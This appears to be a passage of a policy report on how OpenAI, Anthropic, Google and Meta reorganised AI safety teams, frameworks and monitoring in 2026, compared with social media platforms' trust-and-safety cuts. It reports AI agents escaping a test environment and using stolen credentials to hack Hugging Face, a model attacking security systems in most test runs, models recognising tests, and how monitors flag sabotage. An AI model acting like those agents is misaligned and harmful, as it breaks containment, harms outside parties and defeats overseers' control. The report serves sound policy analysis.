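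A larger change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. His work had included training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

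There is a reasonable case for the merger, because many safety measures depend on how a model is trained, and safety staff who work with the training teams can act before a problem is built in. The risk is that one manager must now weigh safety objections against research deadlines she is also responsible for. Which effect is larger depends on whether safety staff can still take an objection to someone outside that chain of command.

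#### The Preparedness dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the statement to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

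The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree mainly about what to call the arrangement, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

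Constantin objected that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. By OpenAI's account Jain has that view, but Jain is one executive with several departments, not a team whose only task is to compare risks. The arrangement would be weakest against a danger that spans several risk areas, such as a model that uses hacking skills to interfere with its own training. Minutes or risk assessments from after July could show whether anyone still considers these areas together.

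### Resignations and dismissals

In February 2026 safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not name a decision he objected to. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI, argued in the New York Times against its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Resignations like these show what some insiders think, but satisfied colleagues seldom make their views public.

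The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI began with a security failure. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

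In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason.

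The researchers gave a very different account of the same events in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts on X. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

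These accounts disagree more about motive than about conduct. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside evaluator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages to METR, and examples of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff outside its safety teams.

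Whatever the motive, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators, for fear of losing their jobs. Evaluators who rely on employees for information would then learn less. The three said they feared that employees were already holding back, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

### Google and Meta in 2026

In August 2026, Google moved its responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes concern that the team would lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats.

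Google moved these people away from the researchers who build its models, whereas Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had moved theirs closer. Critics objected to both kinds of move, with some reason. Staff inside a laboratory see a model early but answer to the people who want to release it, while staff outside may be freer to object but learn of a problem too late. A department that handles a company's public affairs also has its own reasons to avoid bad news. Google's change can be judged by whether the team still receives models before release and can delay a release by objecting.

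In a smaller case, Meta hired staff in June 2026 from Virtue AI, a start-up that had done AI security work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. It let them go four months later. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and reported that Meta blamed clashing work styles. Meta said its AI division remained focused on safety. Meta lost safety specialists it had recently recruited, though it may have replaced them or given their work to others.

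### Two loosened commitments

AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These are the closest equivalent to a platform's written rules, but they bind the company rather than its users.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined rising levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards, and to keep it paused until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what other developers did.

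The third version, from February 2026, removed that unconditional pause. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take by itself from those it recommends to the whole industry. It still promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and a published list of safety goals.

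The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development. It said that some of the safeguards it had required of itself, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, might be impossible for one company to achieve without government help. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities had given less clear results than it had expected in 2023.

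The first argument is stronger if Anthropic's rivals are more careless and would continue even if Anthropic stopped. Its weakness is that every developer can make it, and if each company will stop only when the others do, none will stop first. The original promise was valuable because it committed Anthropic to stop without waiting for the others. The new conditions also depend on the company's own judgement. Outsiders can check whether a required safeguard exists more easily than whether Anthropic's leaders think they are ahead.

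#### OpenAI's provision about rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

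If a competitor releases a model that gives anyone detailed help with cyberattacks, attackers can use that model instead, so OpenAI's strict filters prevent fewer attacks while still obstructing honest users. Loosening the filters might then reduce safety only slightly. But attackers could still gain from having two such models if one is better or cheaper. OpenAI also decides whether the conditions for a change are met, and it would benefit commercially from looser filters. The requirement to announce any change is therefore the most useful of the four, because it gives others a chance to object.

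The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would deal with manipulation through its usage rules and guidance for model behaviour instead.

### OpenAI's training pause

The rest of the framework had a visible effect in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but did not invoke the provision about rivals.

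Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a wider pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. After the two weeks, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while the largest run stayed on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model.

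It is hard to say how much credit the written commitment deserves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. But the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks before. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said in its September statement that the two-week pause came after the incident and gave it time to harden the training systems. Because both causes were present, the episode shows that OpenAI will accept a delay in such circumstances, but not that the framework would have been enough without an embarrassing break-in.

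#### What OpenAI changed during the pause

Before July, OpenAI monitored the internal use of its most advanced models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, but not every training or test run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. An additional requirement for Astra covers all its use of tools.

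The monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. These check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat the safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

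OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, a substantial ongoing demand. This figure is unrelated to the company's 2023 promise to give Superalignment 20% of all the computing power it had secured, which was for research.

OpenAI also reported better behaviour from the model itself. In tests with prompts designed to get around restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

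These are the company's own tests, and the second ran in a simulation. Capable models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes a result of zero weaker evidence. At 91.5%, about one prompt in twelve still succeeded against the model, and the separate misuse filters must catch those. OpenAI accepted more over-enforcement, in moderation terms, to miss less abuse, and warned that the filters would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

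According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that, at the time, the company had weaker safeguards on some of its own experiments than on customers' use of its models.

### Anthropic's added safeguards

Anthropic strengthened its misuse filters before it loosened its pause commitment. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security around the model and classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could not rule that out.

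In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a general slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside specialists with continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal authority, the evaluators are there at Anthropic's invitation. Amodei asked governments to make the arrangement compulsory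 for all leading developers.

By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding was unflattering for a company whose chief executive was calling for restraint, which suggests that the evaluators could publish unfavorable results.

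#### The November delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until its misuse filters improve, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

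*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that make models more powerful to projects such as alignment. The reassignment may prove more valuable than the six-week delay itself, since the extra time is useful only if people spend it on safety.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the delay does not bind Anthropic's rivals, the company may lose much of its lead and still do little to change when the first dangerous model appears.

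Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would risk an employee exposing it. The embedded evaluators are better placed to settle the question, because they could compare the company's computing plans from before the decision with how it used its computers in December.

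Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so it had new shareholders to satisfy when it announced the delay. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a newly listed company's share price in a single day, but investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for slowing down.

In February, Anthropic gave up a rule that would have forced it to pause, but nine months later it chose to slow down anyway. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company is still willing to slow down for safety, but it now decides when and by how much.

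### Staff numbers and spending

None of these announcements gives a company's total safety staff at two dates under one definition, which would be the most useful figure. Australia's eSafety Commissioner obtained such figures from X Corp. by legal order. The figures above for AI developers cover single teams or transfers: about two dozen people at Meta in 2022, "hundreds" at Microsoft in 2023, and about 90 at Google and more than 100 at Anthropic in 2026.

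Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, provided the closest thing to a before-and-after count for the company. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that departures had reduced them to about 16. His estimate covers long-term safety research and excludes other safety staff, such as those who run misuse filters. It also predates the expansion of monitoring in 2026, so it does not describe OpenAI's safety work today.

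Reorganisations make safety staff harder to count. After a company merges its safety and research teams, an engineer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests could be counted as either, and the company could report growth in safety staff by relabelling existing employees. Anthropic's transfer is easier to interpret because the 100 employees had previously worked on capabilities. But nobody can calculate a growth rate without knowing how many people already worked on alignment and security. If the 100 return to their old teams when pretraining starts, the increase will have lasted only a few weeks.

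## How far the comparison with AI developers holds

AI developers do not publish the staff figures that would show directly whether their safeguards are shrinking. Anyone who wants to predict what will happen to those safeguards has to reason from cases with better records, and the social media platforms are the closest. The argument from that precedent has four premises:

Premise 1: One company pays for and directs all the safeguard layers on its product.

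Premise 2: Cost, competition and politics press on all of those layers at once.

Premise 3: The harm that follows a cut comes late, is spread over many people, or is hard to trace to the cut.

Premise 4: Customers, courts and regulators respond late, or only to some harms.

Conclusion: An AI developer's safeguards will tend to weaken together.

Premises 1 and 2 are the reasons the layers would weaken at the same time, and premises 3 and 4 are the reasons nobody would stop it. The argument depends on both pairs, because a joint decline would not last long if outsiders noticed it quickly and could force a repair.

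### What other writers have taken from social media

In Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made*, from early 2024, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI shares five traits that had made social media harmful: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They expected AI companies to come under pressure to put ads in chatbot conversations, and they wanted governments to regulate early and enforce antitrust law. OpenAI later planned to advertise in ChatGPT, and Zoë Hitzig headlined her resignation essay "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.", according to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026).

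Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared chatbots with social media on 21 features and found 12 in common, including moderation and decisions that outsiders cannot inspect. She concluded that, for regulation, the two differed mostly in degree. She recommended giving outside researchers access and investing more in trust and safety, because AI companies had no teams as large as the platforms'.

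People who had worked at platforms drew similar lessons. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argued from her experience in TikTok's safety teams that AI developers could save years by borrowing the platforms' methods, such as assessing risks before launch. A former Twitter and Meta employee who led work with governments wrote in *Fortune* (2025) that regulators acted only when the platforms were too embedded to control.

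Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, were more positive about the platforms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, they pointed out that X still removes child exploitation material and that Meta still has about 80 pages of rules, while OpenAI's usage guidelines were little more than 1,000 words long. They recommended independent oversight, which their own board provides.

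Most of these writers draw lessons from the platforms' history that AI companies could adopt. The argument from precedent concerns what happens after a company adopts them. By 2022 Twitter employed experienced safety staff, consulted outside advisers and provided open data to researchers, but it gave up most of this within a year. An AI developer that followed the advice to build larger teams might likewise not keep them when money was short.

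### One company behind every layer

OpenAI and Anthropic closely resemble social media platforms in that each company controls its own safeguards. Each trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, runs the filters that check for misuse, protects the models from theft, writes its own safety framework and chooses which outsiders get internal access.

AI developers don't control every safeguard. Vykhrest notes that the businesses that build products on general-purpose models are often separate from the models' developers and can add their own filters. Evaluators such as METR provide another outside check.

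These extra layers still depend heavily on the developer. A business can filter its own product, but it cannot stop an accident inside the developer's laboratory, where the attack on Hugging Face began. Evaluators can examine only what the developer lets them. Twitter's failure to catch known abuse images shows the same dependence, since outside experts had identified the images but Twitter ran the matching program.

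A more important difference is that AI safeguards are partly built into the product. Appel observes that chatbot moderation mostly happens before the user sees anything, partly through training. A model that has learned to refuse questions about nerve agents will keep refusing even if the company dismisses everyone who trained it, whereas a platform that dismisses its reviewers falls behind the same day. Cuts at an AI developer would take effect later, when users found new ways around the refusals or the company trained its next model with fewer people.

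Trained refusals are also not permanent. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta data scientist now at the University of Southern California, said on the *Scaling Laws* podcast that research suggests later training can hide a dangerous ability without removing it, so other people can bring it back (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025).

### Whether the same pressures apply

AI misuse filters are mostly automated, so a developer needs far fewer reviewers than Facebook did and would save less by dismissing them. Its larger safety cost is the computing power used for monitoring. A developer short of computing power could check a sample of its models' actions instead of all of them, and save most of that cost without laying anyone off. Journalists learned of the platforms' cuts largely because people lost their jobs, so they might not learn of a reduction in monitoring.

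Business customers could push in the other direction, since they pay for AI directly and want it to be reliable. A bank has good reason to avoid an AI agent that might break into other companies' servers. But it gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a weapon, and the filter hinders the bank whenever it blocks the bank's own security team. Paying customers may therefore press for looser settings on that kind of safeguard. Similarly, X could satisfy its advertisers without removing hateful posts.

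Political pressure should also affect AI safeguards less evenly than it affected platforms' moderation, and is more likely to weaken rules about hateful or political answers than filters against weapons. Conservatives attacked the moderation of posts about elections, COVID-19 and gender as censorship, but no comparable constituency wants AI to help people make biological weapons. AI companies do face the complaint about bias that platforms faced earlier. Appel recalls the outcry in early 2024 when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and cites several studies that found a left-leaning bias in chatbots.

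The damage could still spread if the same staff handle both kinds of rule. David Sullivan, who heads the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, said on the podcast that AI companies tend to have separate teams for catastrophic risk, for bias and accountability, and for everyday abuse, and that these teams do not talk to each other enough. He wants companies to break down those divisions. That would probably improve decisions, but he did not mention that keeping the teams separate makes a political attack on one less likely to weaken the others.

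The events of 2026 are harder to fit into the argument. OpenAI strengthened several safeguards at once after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic did the same in November. Each company could do this because it controlled every layer.

Premises 1 and 2 therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one above, which is that an AI developer's safeguards will tend to strengthen or weaken together, depending on the pressure it faces. The argument that they will weaken depends on which kind of pressure usually prevails. Twitter and Meta made their first cuts under financial pressure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has faced comparable financial pressure, so their behaviour in 2026 shows how they respond to a security scare but is little evidence of how they would respond to a financial one.

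### Harm that is too rare to count

Hate speech is common enough for researchers to measure from small samples of posts. The worst harms from AI might happen once or never, so a decline in the safeguards against them is much harder to see.

If catastrophes are rare, five years without one gives almost no evidence of whether cuts to safeguards have quadrupled the risk. Suppose good safeguards hold the chance of a catastrophe to 1% a year and cuts raise it to 4%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 95% (0.99⁵) with the good safeguards and 82% (0.96⁵) with the weakened ones. Someone who began by thinking the two situations equally likely would, after five such years, put the chance that the safeguards were still good at about 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.82)).

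AI accidents can be easier to trace than a rise in slurs. The date, victim and culprit of the attack on Hugging Face are all known, for example. Less severe accidents like this are the best available substitute for a prevalence figure, because they are more frequent than catastrophes and often have the same causes. But a company with poor monitoring will detect fewer of them, so a fall in reported accidents could mean that safeguards have improved or that they have got worse.

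Outsiders who study AI developers also have an advantage over those who studied platforms. Anyone can send a chatbot the same dangerous-looking requests every month and record how many it answers, without needing data from the company. Global Witness tested TikTok in a similar way by submitting false election ads. However, this method works only on models the public can use, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running in an internal test.

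Everyday harms have to be measured differently. Iyer, who used to count rule-breaking posts at Meta, now thinks those counts are a poor guide to harm and prefers to ask users what they experienced. A remark like "nice sweater" breaks no rule, but the person who received it may know it was bullying. Surveys could show whether chatbots are flattering or manipulating people more than before, but they would not detect a weakened weapons filter.

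### Whether outsiders would respond sooner

AI developers have less legal protection in the United States than platforms do. Section 230 protects platforms only for what users post, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product. According to Carozza and Nossel, legal experts largely agree that chatbots will not have the same protection. The threat of damages could make developers careful before any regulator acts. But a lawsuit requires that someone has already been harmed, and lawsuits are slow, as the US states' case against Meta was.

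Europe and several American states also have safety laws specifically for AI developers. To see what these laws do, suppose a developer dismisses half of the people who test its models for biological risks.

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose models four main duties, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. The Code is voluntary, as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, but the duties are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

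The Code comes close to regulating staff numbers. A company that signs it promises that its leadership will oversee the resources for risk management, including people, money and computing power, and that these will be "appropriate" to the risks. The company must also reassess its safety framework if it has reason to believe its safeguards have become much less effective. If it updates the framework, it must send the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days and explain what changed and why.

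In the imagined case, the company would not have to announce the dismissals. The AI Office could ask how the company had decided that the remaining staff were enough, and might learn of the cut if the cut led to a new framework. The public would see at most a summary, from which the company could remove sensitive commercial information. To object, the AI Office would have to show that the remaining resources were not "appropriate", which is difficult before anything has gone wrong.

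The Code is also relevant to reorganisations, because one way to comply is to have an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitor risk. OpenAI's merger of safety and research under one vice president in July 2026 fits poorly with that arrangement. It does not prove a breach, because another executive could monitor risk and the Code accepts other arrangements. The AI Office can find out whether OpenAI complies.

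The Hugging Face attack is the first enforcement test of these rules, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Under the Code, a company must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. But some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). If they are right, the Act does not cover the internal experiments that have so far caused the most alarming accidents. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

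#### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

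The law would not require the developer in the example to disclose the dismissals either. If the developer had committed to a particular biological test in its framework, it would have to keep running that test or publicly explain why it had stopped. But it could keep running the test with too few people to do it well. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

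An employee who knew about the cut could report it, but the new protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. METR is not on that list, so this part of the law would not protect a researcher who told METR too much. California's general whistleblower law still applies.

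Earlier drafts of California's AI safety law were stricter. One would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Late amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to another analysis published by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

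The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Two of its four categories require a death or injury, and a third requires harm on a catastrophic scale. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the definition did not cover the OpenAI attack, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law, after previously opposing it. This request is a counterexample to the idea that safeguards steadily erode, but it is consistent with competitive pressure, because a company that expects to spend more on safety after an accident has a reason to want its rivals to spend more too.

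New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither California's law nor the EU's Code requires developers to publish how many people work on safety, whereas Europe's platform rules require companies to disclose how many moderators they have.

Premise 4 thus holds less firmly for AI than it did for Twitter in 2022. AI developers must now publicly explain loosening a written commitment, although they can still expect to go unnoticed for some time if they keep the commitment but quietly remove the people or computers supporting it.

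### Erosion or correction

Some people reject the precedent because they think the platforms had been removing too much. On this view, the changes after 2022 repaired a fault and are not evidence about safeguards that work well. Meta's estimate of its mistaken removals supports their case. Iyer, who does not oppose trust and safety, agreed on the podcast that platforms had made real mistakes about what people could say and that some complaints of censorship were "well-needed". He doubted that most people in the field would ask for more staff, because "you can't just spend more money and solve this".

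This is a good defence of Meta's higher thresholds for mild violations, and perhaps of YouTube's greater tolerance for videos in the public interest. It does not justify the loss of most of Twitter's safety engineers, who would have been needed to make the filters more accurate. Nor does it explain why Twitter and Meta closed the data tools that let outsiders check the results, which a company confident that it is correcting errors would have little reason to do.

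AI developers will face the same argument. OpenAI has warned that its hacking filters sometimes block legitimate work, and a future decision to relax them might be reasonable. To judge whether such a change fixed an overly strict filter or weakened a needed safeguard, outsiders would need to know how many harmless requests the filter blocks and how many dangerous ones it lets through, measured on the same test before and after the change. The first figure alone would not be enough, just as Meta's reported fall in mistakes is not.

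### Predictions that could fail

If the platforms are a good guide, several things should happen at AI developers that outsiders could check.

| Prediction | Public indicator | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and policy staff go before reviewers | Safety staff by role at two dates, under one definition | Even cuts, or cuts that begin with reviewers |
| Thresholds move before written rules | The same test requests, sent to each new model | Written commitments loosen while filters hold or tighten |
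| Outside access shrinks | Who may test a model before release, for how long, and whether they may publish | Evaluators keep their access after an unfavourable report |
| Rivals follow the first mover | Dates and stated reasons for changes to safety frameworks | One company loosens a rule and its rivals keep theirs for years |
| Legally required safeguards survive | Required reports compared with voluntary measures | A company under pressure drops both kinds equally |

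Twitter's cuts fell mainly on engineers and policy staff, but no AI developer has published comparable numbers. Microsoft and OpenAI closed teams made up mostly of advisers and long-term researchers, while the daily work of filtering and monitoring grew in 2026. This loosely fits the pattern, but many members of those teams moved to other teams, and Anthropic has recently moved engineers towards safety. The prediction also needs adapting because AI developers have few reviewers to keep, and the closest equivalent is the staff who run the misuse filters daily.

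The platform evidence only partly supports the idea that companies loosen their enforcement thresholds rather than their published rules. YouTube changed its threshold and left its rules largely alone, but Meta changed both on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far done the reverse, loosening written commitments while the filters they described became stricter. That may partly reflect disclosure rules, since California's law makes companies publish a changed framework but not a changed threshold. A university or public agency could test whether thresholds are changing by running the same requests on the models every month, including harmless ones to catch over-enforcement.

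Outside access shrank at both Twitter and Meta, but the evidence from AI developers is mixed. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators more access, while OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved communication with the evaluator METR. Anthropic's promise will mean more if the company keeps it when an evaluator's report could delay a profitable release.

**Rivals.** Anthropic loosened its framework ten months after OpenAI did. The order fits the prediction, but the two companies could have reached similar conclusions separately, as Meta and Twitter probably did with their layoffs in November 2022. Both policies now refer to competitors, so a competitor's retreat could give either company a reason in its own policy to follow. One company's restraint might also encourage another's, since Anthropic's training delay came a few months after OpenAI's pause. The Future of Life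 Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's requirements as they stood in late 2025, which provides a baseline for later comparisons.

Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety is turning into legal compliance rather than collapsing, with collaboration "replaced by paperwork". Platformer says that European law drew the companies' attention to compliance, while in the United States they "could simply relax". Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) reports that trust-and-safety workers who wrote in response were sharply divided over this account. What regulators won from X and Meta, and what they did not, mostly supports the account.

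It is too early to judge this for AI. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers only in August. If the prediction is right, a developer that runs short of money will keep updating its framework and filing incident reports on time but cut the computing power for monitoring and the research that no law requires. Its published documents would look much the same as before the cuts.
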